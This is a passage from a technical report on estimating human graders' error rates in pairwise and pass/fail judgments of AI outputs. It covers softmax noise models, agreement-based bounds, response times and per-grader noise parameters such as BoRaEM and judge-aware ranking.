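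Another option is to take the gaps from outside scores. Sun and colleagues did this in a simulation with no human graders. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true quality of AI answers and generated verdicts from the logistic formula. As they raised β from 0.5 to 10, the simulated error rate fell from 38% to 5%. With real graders, one could use the same scores and fit β to the graders' choices. This works only if the scores measure what the graders are judging. If the reward model scores some answers wrongly, graders who judge those answers correctly will appear to make errors.

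The simulation also showed that ordinary pairs can be hard. To create close calls, the researchers generated ten answers to each prompt and took the two ranked in the middle. Two answers picked at random were, on average, about as close in score as these middle pairs. A grader's error rate therefore depends on how the pairs were chosen as well as on the grader. The same person, with the same β, will have a much lower error rate on a batch that pairs the best answers with the worst.

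One can also estimate the gaps from a network of comparisons, in which each output appears in several pairs. Suppose graders choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under the softmax model, each of those gaps corresponds to βd = 1, so the gap between A and C corresponds to βd = 2, and graders should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they choose A much less often than that, the model doesn't fit.

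Networks need a lot of data. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena as a case with plenty, since it has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models and each model appears in over 26,000 on average. But those comparisons measure the gap between two models, whereas a grader sees one answer from each. The better model sometimes writes the worse answer, and a grader who then picks the other model's answer has made no mistake. So a model's 30% loss rate doesn't mean that graders erred 30% of the time. Estimating the error rate requires the gaps between individual answers, but in the data that developers use to train reward models, each answer typically appears in only one comparison.

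### Passing or failing a single output

The model needs only a small change for pass/fail grading. The grader compares the perceived quality with a threshold, c, and passes the output if the perceived quality is higher. The chance of a pass is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(q − c))).

The formulas for averaging error and agreement over items still apply, with the distance from the threshold, |q − c|, in place of the quality gap, |d|. Outputs near the threshold produce most of the errors and most of the disagreements, much as HealthBench's physicians disagreed mainly on borderline responses.

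The closed form is harder to carry over because it assumes that the distances average zero. If quality is normally distributed, this means that half the outputs deserve a pass. The formula would not suit HealthBench, where physicians gave a pass 77% of the time.

Graders may also have different thresholds. Suppose an output is 0.5 above the usual threshold, in units where β is 1, and a strict grader's threshold is 1 higher than usual. That grader will fail the output 62% of the time, even though most graders would pass it. The strict grader often fails good outputs and rarely passes bad ones, a pattern that Dawid and Skene's separate error rates can represent. Moods also matter more in pass/fail grading than in comparisons. A generous mood mostly cancels out in a comparison because it raises the scores of both outputs, but in pass/fail grading it raises the score of the one output and doesn't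 change the threshold.

### Graders who sometimes guess

Under the softmax model, errors become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. Real graders sometimes pick the wrong output even when the gap is huge, because they click the wrong button or stop paying attention. A lapse rate, λ, allows for this. On a share λ of items the grader guesses whatever the gap, and on the rest the grader follows the softmax model. The chance of an error on an item becomes

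λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(β|d|)).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a version with a lapse rate of 10%, in which the person follows the softmax model 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Half of those random choices will be wrong, so the error rate can't fall below 5%.

Adding a 10% lapse rate to the three-level example raises the error rate from 23.1% to 25.8% and lowers the agreement rate from 68.2% to 64.8%. Most of the extra errors fall on the easy pairs. The chance of an error almost doubles where βd is 3, from 4.7% to 9.3%, but rises only from 37.8% to 39.0% where βd is 0.5, because a grader who is already close to guessing loses little accuracy by guessing outright.

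This difference can reveal lapses. If two graders disagree on nearly 10% of pairs that anyone paying attention would find obvious, a lapse rate of about 10% each would explain it. Without a lapse rate, the model can fit those disagreements only with a lower β, which wrongly predicts many more errors on the close pairs too.

Shejole and colleagues describe a nearly identical older model, Crowd-BT, in which a grader follows the logistic formula most of the time and reverses it otherwise. On every item, a grader who reverses 5% of verdicts is as likely to err as one who guesses on 10%, so no amount of data on their choices could distinguish the two.

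Inattentive graders may, however, favour irrelevant features, such as an output's position on the screen, rather than guess at random. Another model that Shejole and colleagues describe, Factor-BT, replaces the coin flip with this kind of bias, which can break the assumption that graders err independently. If two graders see the outputs in the same order and both pick the left-hand one when their attention lapses, they will agree more often than two who flip coins, without being any more accurate.

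## How far agreement alone fixes the error rate

For an agreement rate of 73%, the constant-error model gave an error rate of 16%, and the model with normal gaps and noise gave 20%. Both models assume that graders err independently and that on every item they are more likely to pick the right output than the wrong one. Even if these assumptions hold, 73% agreement is consistent with any error rate from 16% to 27%.

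### The range for two graders

For each item, let p be the chance that a grader picks the first output, and let x = |2p − 1|, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a certain verdict. If graders lean the right way, x is the same quantity as t in the softmax model, so again

A = (1 + average of x²) / 2 and e = (1 − average of x) / 2.

Agreement therefore fixes the average of x² at 2A − 1, whereas the error rate needs the average of x. Two facts limit how far apart these can be. Since x lies between 0 and 1, x² is never larger than x, so the average of x is at least 2A − 1. And the average of x² minus the square of the average of x is a variance, which can't be negative, so the average of x is at most √(2A − 1). Putting both limits into the formula for e gives

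(1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2 ≤ e ≤ 1 − A.

The error rate is lowest in the constant-error model, where x is the same for every item. It is highest when x is always 0 or 1, which means that graders judge some items perfectly and flip a coin on the rest. With A = 0.73, they judge 46% of items perfectly and flip a coin on the other 54%. They agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 73% of all items. Each grader is wrong on half of the second group, so the error rate is 27%.

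The two ends differ only in the share of items both graders get wrong, which is 2.6% at the lower end and 13.5% at the upper.

Every value in between is possible too. Suppose graders err 11.7% of the time on 78% of the items and flip a coin on the other 22%. They again agree 73% of the time, and their error rate is 20%.

The upper end of the range is never more than twice the lower end. The range is widest when A is 62.5%, where it spans 12.5 percentage points. At 95% agreement, it runs from 2.6% to 5%.

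These limits apply if all graders have the same chance of error on a given item, or if each item's graders are picked at random from a large pool and p is the pool's average. They can fail if the same two people grade everything, because two graders with different error rates can average as low as 13.5% at this level of agreement, as the constant-error calculation showed.

### Coin flips between equally good outputs

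At the upper end of the range, all the errors come from coin flips. Half the flips are wrong if one answer is better and the grader can't see it, but none are wrong if the two answers are equally good, and the verdicts look the same in both cases. If the coin-flip items in the example were all exact ties, the graders would have made no errors, so the range widens to 0–27% for anyone who doesn't count flips on exact ties as errors.

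The usual models count a grader's misses on exact ties as errors. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) defines the true answer for an exact tie as a coin flip, which a grader will miss half the time.

Which convention makes sense depends on how the verdicts are used. For ranking two AI models, coin flips on tied pairs give each model half the wins, which is the correct split. But if the verdicts are used to train a reward model, either verdict on a tied pair teaches it a preference that doesn't exist.

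Giving graders a "tie" button helps only if they all use it the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts compared items in pairs for aesthetic quality. Some never declared a tie, while others declared one on up to 25.7% of pairs. Experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus, which suggests that at least some of the pairs they called ties did differ in quality.

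### What a third and a fourth grader add

Adding a third grader to each item does not narrow the range of possible error rates in pairwise comparison when the order of the outputs is randomised. As the TripScore check showed, the share of unanimous items is (3A − 1)/2 however the graders behave. The only other information in three verdicts is how often unanimous votes favour the first output rather than the second, and random ordering makes that split even.

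A fourth grader does add something. Score each verdict +1 for the first output and −1 for the second, then multiply the four scores on an item. The average product is (2p − 1)⁴, which is x⁴. The product is −1 when the graders split three to one and +1 when they are unanimous or split two to two. So

average of x⁴ = 1 − 2 × (share of items with a three-to-one split).

Write M₂ for the average of x² and M₄ for the average of x⁴. The upper limit on the error rate becomes

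e ≤ (1 − √(M₂³ / M₄)) / 2,

which graders reach if they flip a coin on some items and have one common error rate on all the others. The lower limit becomes

e ≥ w(1 − √c) / 2, where c = (M₂ − M₄)/(1 − M₂) and w = (1 − M₂)²/(1 − 2M₂ + M₄).

Graders reach this one if they judge some items perfectly and have one common error rate on the remaining share w of the batch.

In the three-level example from the softmax model, graders agreed 68.2% of the time and the true error rate was 23.1%. With two graders per pair, the agreement rate only narrows the error rate to between 19.8% and 31.8%. Four graders would split three to one on 38.0% of pairs, which makes M₄ 0.240 and narrows the range to 22.0–27.6%. The error rate would be 27.6% if graders guessed at random on 45% of pairs and erred 9% of the time on the rest, and 22.0% if they made no errors on 21% of pairs and erred 28% of the time on the rest.

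The share of pairs that split graders three to one is informative because it varies with the mix of items even when agreement doesn't. At 68.2% agreement, graders with the same error rate on every pair would split three to one on 43% of pairs, while graders who either know the answer or guess would do so on 32%. Measuring this share precisely takes a lot of data. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three points either way, which alone can move an end of the range by one to three and a half points.

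A fifth grader again adds nothing, but a sixth makes it possible to estimate the average of x⁶. With enough graders, one can estimate p for each item. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people each judged the same 400 pairs of answers, one from an AI system and one from a real online platform. For each pair, they chose the answer they preferred and the one that seemed more human. A hundred verdicts on one question about one pair are enough to estimate p to within about ten percentage points. One can then estimate the error rate as the average share of votes that go against the majority, still assuming that the majority is right. Even with 100 graders, this estimate is slightly too low for items where p is near 50%. If p is exactly 50%, the smaller side gets about 46% of the votes on average.

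### Why one noise parameter gives one answer

A softmax model with a single β turns 73% agreement into a single error rate, although the data allow a range. The extra precision comes from assumptions about the shape of the noise and the distribution of the gaps. The table shows several versions, each with β, or the size of the noise, set to reproduce 73% agreement.

| Assumed noise | Assumed gaps | Error rate |
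|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 19.8% |
| Logistic | Normal | 19.5% |
| Logistic, with 10% lapses | Normal | 18.8% |
| Logistic | Exponential | 20.2% |
| Logistic | All equal | 16.1% |
| Logistic | 45% obvious pairs, 55% near-ties | 23.4% |

In the last row, βd is 6 for the obvious pairs and 0.3 for the near-ties.

The choice between logistic and normal noise hardly matters here. Adding lapses lowers the estimated error rate by a little under one point, because the agreement rate is fixed and β must rise to offset the lapses. The model then has fewer errors on close pairs and more on easy ones, which brings it nearer to constant error. In the three-level example, adding lapses raised the error rate because β stayed fixed.

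The distribution of gaps affects the error rate much more. The last two rows have the same noise and the same agreement rate, but their error rates are seven points apart. Someone who reports "β = 2.4, so graders err 19.5% of the time" has assumed a distribution of gaps, which data from two graders per item can't confirm.

A related problem arises in learning a utility function from people's choices. Ge and colleagues show that with ordinary noise, such as logistic or normal, no method can efficiently learn to predict the right verdicts for every possible batch of pairs. A batch might consist of pairs so close that people's answers are nearly coin flips. Their positive result requires, among other conditions, a limit on how common such pairs are. This limit is an assumption about the batch, and it rules out any block of exact coin flips and therefore the upper end of the range above.

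### Response times

All these calculations also assume that graders are more often right than wrong. Economists have studied what happens without that assumption. It was already known that if the noise can have any shape, you can't infer from choices alone which option a person prefers. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can provide the missing information.

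A majority may have weak preferences and a minority strong ones. Suppose 60% of graders find answer 1 slightly better and 40% find answer 2 much better. Most graders pick answer 1, but the average perceived quality is higher for answer 2. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person's attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. They pick the sure payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has a slightly higher average utility. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the sure payment has the higher average utility.

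Response times help because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better. If the minority had strong preferences, its verdicts would tend to come early. The test counts the verdicts for each answer up to every possible cut-off time. If answer 1 is never behind, and is ahead at some point, it has the higher average utility, whatever the shape of the noise. Suppose 100 graders judge a pair and 60 choose answer 1. If answer 1 leads 10 to 4 after one minute, 30 to 15 after two, and is never behind at any other time, it passes the test. If answer 2 leads 12 to 8 after one minute, answer 1 fails, and the test doesn't show which answer has the higher average utility.

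The result depends on several conditions.

1. The noise must average zero, so that the average perceived gap equals the true one.
2. A larger perceived gap must always give a faster answer. Extra randomness in the timing does no harm if it comes from an independent source and doesn't systematically reverse this relationship.
3. One must know how often people choose each option and how long they take, separately for each pair. In practice that requires many timed verdicts on the same pair, far more than most grading projects collect.

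The second condition is doubtful for long AI outputs, because graders spend much of their time reading. It would also fail if hurried graders tended to favour short answers, because their verdicts would come first for a reason unrelated to how large a gap they saw.

If the conditions hold, one can estimate the error rate as the share of votes for the losing answer, averaged over pairs. "Error" here means choosing the option with the lower average utility. Physicians who all remember an outdated dose could still pass the test while agreeing on the wrong answer.

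Response times can also help rank two outputs that nobody has compared. If people choose z over x slowly and z over y quickly, then x is probably closer to z in quality and so better than y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make this precise for symmetric noise. For each comparison, if people choose z with probability p, they take the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for choosing z. When p is 75%, for example, that is the 33rd percentile. The comparison with the longer time has the smaller quality gap. With real graders, this could help order the unobserved quality gaps.

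*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to train reward models. It ranks comparisons by a sign of how strong the preference was, such as a quick response or high agreement among graders. It ranks them within groups, for instance separately for each grader, because some people respond faster than others. The reward model then learns to give larger quality gaps to the comparisons ranked higher.

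In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched ordinary training with 61–83% as much data. To test it with real graders, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of AI answers. Sorting by response time did poorly, perhaps because the recorded time included rating the strength of the preference and writing a justification. Sorting by agreement among the four graders worked better, raising the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Using the graders' own ratings of preference strength raised it by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

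None of this estimates an error rate. The method treats low agreement as a sign that two answers are close in quality, and it would do the same for a pair on which graders firmly disagree. It also discards ties. But a dataset like MultiPref has the four verdicts per pair that the calculation with three-to-one splits needs, so it could narrow the range of possible error rates for its graders if we first decided how to handle ties.

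### Ranges for published agreement rates

Applying the formula to a published agreement rate requires knowing how the study counted ties. With three options, the upper limit on the error rate is still 1 − A, because two graders can't agree on an item more often than a single grader picks its most popular option, and the calculation assumes that option is correct. The lower limit comes from the three-option formula in TripScore.

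Qu and colleagues counted "neither" as a third verdict, so the three-option version applies to their 71.7%.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement on 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. The figures mostly fit a choice between two options. Fleiss' kappa is 0.428, which is exactly 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, as expected if experts chose each option equally often. But the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, and with only two options, 71.4% agreement would require 57.1%. A few ties could explain the difference, and they would lower the bottom of the error-rate range by about one point.

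In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare AI reconstructions of scientific figures as PowerPoint slides. Graders declared a tie in about 30% of their verdicts. On the 154 pairs that more than one person judged, graders agreed 59.1% of the time. Fan and colleagues don't state whether this rate includes ties, so the table gives both versions.

The other three rows use agreement rates from earlier sections. GDPval's 71% includes half credit for ties, so it may overstate exact matches. It therefore gives a lower limit on the error rate but no usable upper limit. The pass/fail studies had no tie option.

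| Study | What people graded | Agreement | Range for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Pairs of travel plans | 71.7% | 16–28% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Pairs of research reports | 71.4% | 17–29%, if there were two options |
| Fan and colleagues | Pairs of reconstructed figures | 59.1% | 25–41% with ties counted, 29–41% without |
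| Patwardhan and colleagues, GDPval | Professional work products | 71%, with half credit for ties | At least 17% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench | Medical responses, pass/fail | About 78% | 13–22% |
| *MKA* | Professional work by AI agents, pass/fail | 99.8% | 0.1–0.2% |

The ranges leave out sampling error, which is large for ReFigBench. With only 154 pairs, its agreement rate could be eight points higher or lower, which widens the range to roughly 19–49%. The ranges also hold only if graders err independently and are more likely to be right than wrong on each item. If most of HealthBench's physicians shared a mistaken belief on some criteria, their error rate could be well above 22%.

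A higher agreement rate doesn't guarantee a lower error rate. In the study of research reports, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. If the experts chose both options equally often, these values correspond to agreement rates of about 75% and 67%, and error rates of 15–25% and 21–33%. Since the error ranges overlap, the experts could have erred as often on law as on the arts.

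The same study treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical ceiling on how well any model trained on the labels can match them. The true ceiling is higher unless all the disagreement comes from pairs on which each expert's choice is a coin flip. A model that always picked the option most experts prefer would match a single expert's verdict with probability 1 − e, which here lies between 71.4% and 82.7%. The study's model reached 65.7%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But the model could be as much as 17 points below the ceiling rather than 6, and much of that gap would then be the model's own error.

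## Fitting a noise parameter for each grader

The softmax calculations so far gave every grader the same β. But some graders notice small differences between two answers and others barely notice large ones, and a developer may want to know which are which. Giving each grader s a separate noise parameter, βₛ, allows for this. The chance that grader s prefers output i to output j becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−βₛ(qᵢ − qⱼ))),

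where qᵢ and qⱼ are the qualities of the two outputs. Nobody observes the qualities or the noise parameters, so one has to estimate both from the same verdicts.

This is possible because all the graders judge the same qualities. Suppose grader 1 picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The log-odds of those choices are 1 and 2. Log-odds equal βₛ times the gap in quality, so the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. Grader 2 makes the same choices 62% and 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.5 and 1. The second gap is again twice the first, and grader 2's β is half of grader 1's. If grader 2's percentages were swapped, no set of qualities and noise parameters would fit both graders.

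A grader usually judges each pair once, so estimating β requires pooling verdicts over many pairs. The pairs also have to overlap, so that chains of comparisons link all the outputs.

### An algorithm that estimates both

Shejole and colleagues fit the qualities and βs by expectation-maximisation, rather than by searching directly for the values that make the observed verdicts most probable, which can get stuck on a poor solution. Dawid and Skene used the same kind of procedure for separate error rates. Their version fills in the unknown right answers, whereas this one fills in an artificial variable for each comparison. The variable has no meaning for grading, but it turns the logistic curve into a quadratic that is easy to maximise.

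The algorithm, BoRaEM, works roughly like this:

1. Give every grader a β of 0.8 and every output a quality of zero.
2. For each comparison, multiply the grader's β by the winner's quality minus the loser's. Call the result m, and give the comparison a weight w = tanh(m/2)/(2m). The weight is 0.25 when m is zero and falls to 0.15 when m is 3 or −3.
3. Keep the weights and the βs fixed, and find the best qualities by solving a set of linear equations, one for each output.
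4. Keep the weights and the qualities fixed, and update each grader's β.
5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle, then go back to step 2 with the new estimates. Stop when the fit no longer improves.

The update in step 4 is

βₛ = Σd / (2Σwd²),

where d is the winner's estimated quality minus the loser's and the sums run over all of grader s's comparisons. So d is positive when the grader picked the output with the higher estimated quality and negative otherwise. Take a grader who has judged ten pairs, all with a gap of 1, and picked the better output in seven. Then Σd is 7 − 3 = 4. With all weights at 0.25, β comes out at 0.80. Recomputing the weights gives 0.842, then 0.847, where it stays. A β of 0.847 implies an error rate of 30% at that gap, which matches the three errors in ten.

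The published implementation also adds a prior that pulls every β towards zero, which keeps the estimates stable when a grader has made few comparisons. But a β of zero means guessing, so the prior makes such graders look worse than they are. It would lower the β of the grader in the example from 0.85 to 0.58 and raise the implied error rate from 30% to 36%. If the grader had made 70 correct choices out of 100, the implied rate would be 31%. The prior hardly affects the ranking of the outputs, but it matters when estimating error rates for graders with a dozen verdicts each.

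Shejole and colleagues prove that each round improves the fit and that the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best overall solution. They also prove, under restrictive conditions, that alternating between steps 3 and 4 gets close to the best answer for that round. The theorem covers qualities between −0.1 and 0.1 and βs between −1 and 1. Two items' qualities can then differ by at most 0.2, so even the best grader would be right at most 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must also grow with the number of graders times the number of items. In the larger of their two real datasets, that product is 37 million, but there are only about 250,000 comparisons. The evidence that the algorithm works on ordinary data therefore comes from the tests.

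### Tests on faces and reading passages

In the larger dataset, FaceAge, 4,091 crowdworkers looked at pairs of photographs and picked the older person. In the smaller one, 624 workers compared reading passages for difficulty. Neither dataset involves AI outputs, but the correct answers are known from the people's real ages and the passages' standardised reading levels. The table shows how often each method's estimated qualities put two items in the right order.

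| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all graders alike | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT, a flip rate for each grader | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| BoRaEM, a β for each grader | 79.2% | 69.6% |

Separate βs improved the ranking by 0.2 points on faces and 1.6 on passages. The gain on faces was probably tiny partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age gap. BoRaEM had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 7 seconds on the faces, compared with 83 for an older method that fits the same model by gradient descent.

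The difference grew when the researchers added artificial spammers to the faces data. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately picked the wrong face. As spammers rose to 44% of the pool, the Bradley–Terry ranking got much worse, while the methods with a separate β for each grader deteriorated least.

In simulations with βs spread evenly between −1 and 1, half the graders preferred the worse item. Bradley–Terry did poorly no matter how much data it had, because the two halves' preferences cancelled out. With βs between 0 and 1, Bradley–Terry did better than BoRaEM when comparisons were scarce. The smallest simulation had 500 graders and 2,000 comparisons, or four per grader, which is far too few to estimate anyone's β.

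These tests all measure how well the items are ranked. None checks whether a grader's β gives the right error rate, although the known ages in FaceAge would allow that check.

### Shift, scale and sign

As with a single β, verdicts depend only on the product of β and the quality gap. Doubling every quality and halving every β therefore leaves them unchanged, as does adding 10 to every quality or reversing the sign of every quality and every β. The sign reversal ranks the worst output best, which is the same mirror-image problem as in the simpler models.

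Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that there are no other ambiguities, as long as at least two of the items differ in quality. The logistic curve always rises, so two sets of estimates that give the same probabilities must also give the same products of β and quality gap. For any one grader, every quality gap in the second set is therefore a fixed multiple of the same gap in the first. All graders share one set of qualities, so the multiple is the same for every grader, and each β in the second set must equal the β in the first divided by that multiple. The multiple can be negative, which causes the sign problem.

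The theorem assumes that one knows each grader's probabilities for every pair, as one would with unlimited data. It also assumes that the graders share one set of qualities and don't differ in taste. Yamagata and colleagues make this second assumption in *Relatively Rational* (2024) and show that the ratios between graders' βs can then be recovered from their choices without any calibration data.

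The ratio of two graders' βs doesn't give the ratio of their error rates, which also depends on the gap. If one grader's β is 1 and another's is 2, the first makes 1.4 times as many errors as the second when the gap is 0.5, but 19 times as many when the gap is 3.

Researchers have to fix the scale by convention to get a single answer. Shejole and colleagues set the average quality to zero and its standard deviation to 1. Xu and colleagues also set the average quality to zero, but set the geometric mean of the βs to 1. Under either convention, a β of 1 has no meaning on its own. Shejole and colleagues describe a worker with β = 1 as a perfect annotator, yet such a worker would err 27% of the time when comparing two outputs whose quality differs by 1.

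Xu and colleagues' results show how much the convention matters. In one panel of eight language models used as judges, the βs ran from 0.05 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.5 for a Kimi model. Because the geometric mean has to be 1, the low value pushes all the others up. Without the DeepSeek judge, the Kimi judge's β would be about 2.3, even with the same verdicts. In a larger panel, the same Kimi judge had a β of 1.8 on one dataset and 2.2 on another. We can't tell from these three βs whether it judged better in one setting than in another.

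Fixing the direction of the scale requires an assumption about the graders. Xu and colleagues require every β to be positive, so no grader can systematically prefer worse answers. Shejole and colleagues allow negative values, which lets them detect such a grader, but someone still has to decide which end of the scale is good, usually by assuming that most graders, or the best-known ones, tend to prefer better answers.

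### From β to an error rate

The softmax formula for the error rate also depends only on the product of β and the gap, so rescaling them doesn't change the error rate, and only the choice of sign affects it. If the model is right and the fit is good, we can therefore calculate each grader's error rate even though β has no absolute scale.

This also gives a fairer comparison between graders who have seen different items. Suppose a grader with β = 1 gets only pairs with a gap of 2 and errs on 12% of them, while a grader with β = 2 gets only pairs with a gap of 0.5 and errs on 27%. The second grader has the higher error rate but is more reliable, since on a batch with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the first would err 25% of the time and the second 14%.

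The estimated error rate can still be wrong for other reasons, even when the scale is no problem.

The estimate of β is imprecise when a grader has made few comparisons. If the true β is 1 and all gaps are known to be 1, then 100 comparisons narrow β to between about 0.6 and 1.4, and the error rate to between 19% and 36%. The passages dataset has about 19 comparisons per worker, which would give a range of 12% to 50% for the error rate, too wide to tell a good grader from someone guessing.

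Estimated gaps also tend to be too large, because chance splits look like real differences. If four graders judge pairs so close that every verdict is a coin flip, they split three to one half the time and are unanimous one time in eight. Giving each pair the gap that best fits its four verdicts then produces an estimated error rate of 31%, although the graders are guessing. Linking outputs through many comparisons reduces this problem. A prior that pulls the gaps towards zero also helps, but the size of the prior then affects the answer.

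If each grader has a single β, a physician who is excellent on drug doses but poor on skin conditions gets an intermediate value that is wrong for both. Xu and colleagues describe an extension in which a judge's β can vary with the length of the question. β could also vary by topic, but estimating each extra parameter requires more verdicts from every grader.

In all these calculations, the "better" output is the one with the higher fitted quality. Xu and colleagues warn that their parameter measures how sharply a judge discriminates relative to the fitted ranking, not objective correctness. This applies equally to human graders. If most graders reward length, fitted quality will largely reflect length, and a grader who ignores length and checks the facts would get a low β and a high estimated error rate.

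### How far the confidence intervals can be trusted

Estimates of quality and β should come with a margin of error. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the estimates approach the true values and their errors follow a normal distribution, so the usual 95% confidence intervals apply. The proof assumes that every judge has some chance of seeing every pair.

In simulations with 10 to 100 models and 5 to 20 judges, with 500 artificial datasets per setting, the 95% intervals for the quality scores contained the true score close to 95% of the time. Intervals from a Bradley–Terry model that treated all judges alike contained it less often, and the rate fell further as the data grew. Ignoring the differences between judges biases the scores, and more data shrinks the interval around the biased value.

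Xu and colleagues generated the artificial verdicts from the same model they then fitted, with independent errors and one β per judge. The result therefore shows that the statistics work when the model is true. The framework doesn't allow for biases that judges from the same family may share, which the researchers leave to future work. They also don't report coverage for the βs, which someone estimating graders' error rates would need.

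For real data, they had 18 LLM judges compare answers from 45 models, about 36,000 comparisons in all. They report that the judge-aware intervals were 13.5% narrower on average than the Bradley–Terry ones, and take this as a gain in precision. The narrower intervals are not evidence of greater precision, because the two sets of scores are on different scales. The best and worst models are 1.84 apart in the judge-aware scores and 2.21 apart in the Bradley–Terry scores. Relative to that spread, the judge-aware intervals are slightly wider, at 10.1% against 9.5%.

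The comparison with human votes is more convincing because a rank correlation doesn't depend on scale. On 20 models from Chatbot Arena, the judge-aware ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the Bradley–Terry ranking. Another test used a panel of six weak judges and two strong ones. Fitting a separate β for each judge raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, that reference came from fitting the judge-aware model to all the data, which favours the judge-aware method.

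Xu and colleagues also found that adding judges can make the ranking worse when the total number of comparisons is small, because each judge then makes fewer comparisons. A project that can pay for 2,000 human verdicts would likewise have to choose between a few graders whose βs it can estimate and many whose βs it can't.

### Other ways to describe a grader

Crowd-BT, a 2013 model in which graders sometimes reverse their verdicts, gives each grader a flip rate instead of a noise parameter. The table compares two graders who both err about 33% of the time on a batch with equal numbers of gaps of 0.5, 1 and 3. One has a β of 0.5, and the other has a β of 1 but reverses 19% of verdicts.

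| Quality gap | Errors with β = 0.5 | Errors with β = 1 and 19% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 42.4% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 21.9% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 19.2% |

The two are hard to tell apart until the gap is so large that only a careless or hostile grader would misjudge the comparison. This may be why Crowd-BT and BoRaEM did about equally well on the faces and the passages. Xu and colleagues argue that flip rates suit random or malicious crowdworkers, whereas LLM judges differ mainly in how well they notice small differences. Paid experts are probably more like LLM judges, though they can also click the wrong button by accident.

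Other models describe the items as well as the graders. In GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, each grader has an expertise and each item has a difficulty. The chance of a right label is 1/(1 + exp(−expertise/difficulty)). This is the softmax formula again, with expertise as β and 1/difficulty as the size of the gap. But each item has its own gap, unconnected to any other, so GLAD needs several graders per item but no network of comparisons. It also works for pass/fail grading.

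Han and colleagues go further. In the simplest version of their model, difficulty is subtracted from the grader's ability, so that the chance of a right verdict is

1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

The full version also lets items differ in how sharply they separate good graders from bad ones and in how easily someone can guess the answer. For pass/fail grading, each grader has one ability for good items and another for bad items.

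Because Han and colleagues' model subtracts an item's difficulty from the grader's ability, it can represent items that most graders get wrong, such as the outdated dosage that misled four of the five physicians. In the version without guessing, a grader with an ability of 1 gets an item of difficulty 3 right only 12% of the time, whereas in the softmax model and in GLAD, graders are still right half the time on the hardest possible item. Misleading items are hard to identify, however, because one that should pass but misleads most graders produces nearly the same verdicts as an easy item that should fail. Which explanation the model favours depends mostly on the prior, which makes extreme difficulties unlikely.

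Rasch models, which come from educational testing, describe graders by their severity. In pass/fail grading, severity is the threshold from the softmax model, with β fixed at 1 for every grader. A strict grader and a lenient one will often disagree even though both rank outputs equally well.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a Rasch model to reanalyse human ratings from OpenAI's summarisation project. The model estimates the quality of each summary separately from the severity of its raters, so a summary isn't marked down for having strict raters. But a rater's severity isn't an error rate, because strict ratings are errors only relative to an agreed threshold, which the model doesn't provide.

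Severity also cancels out in pairwise comparison, as a generous mood does. A model for pass/fail grading can give each grader both a β and a severity. Two graders who disagree can then differ in noise, severity or both. Telling these apart requires many items that both have graded, ranging from clearly bad to clearly good.

### When each output appears only once

Most of these methods assume that the same output appears in more than one comparison. In FaceAge, a photograph appears in about 55 comparisons on average. Data for training reward models rarely have such repeats, and often have only one grader per pair.

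Several graders per pair would be enough, since one could then fit a separate gap for each pair, as GLAD does. With one grader per pair, this fails because the best fit makes every gap very large and in the direction of the verdict, so every grader appears perfect.

The gap then has to come from something that the items share, usually a reward model that scores each answer from its text. The gap is the difference between the two answers' scores, and training fits the reward model and the graders' βs together. Because the reward model uses the same features to predict thousands of verdicts, it can't easily fit each one individually.

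As with any outside scores, the reward model's mistakes count against the graders. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time and the reward model picks the better answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on 74% of pairs, so if we treat the reward model as correct, the grader seems to err 26% of the time instead of 10%. This overstates error most for careful graders, who notice problems the reward model misses, such as an arithmetic slip. A reward model that memorises its training data makes graders seem more accurate than they are, because it learns to repeat their mistakes.

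Latent Collective Preference Optimization, a method from 2025, estimates how reliable the labels are while training a language model on them. It uses a flip rate instead of a β and alternates between two steps:

1. For each pair, take the current model's probability, p, that the answer labelled as the winner really is better. Combine it with the current estimate of label reliability, r, to get the probability that the label is right: rp / (rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)).
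2. Train the model further, giving each label a weight equal to that probability. Then set r to the average of the probabilities.

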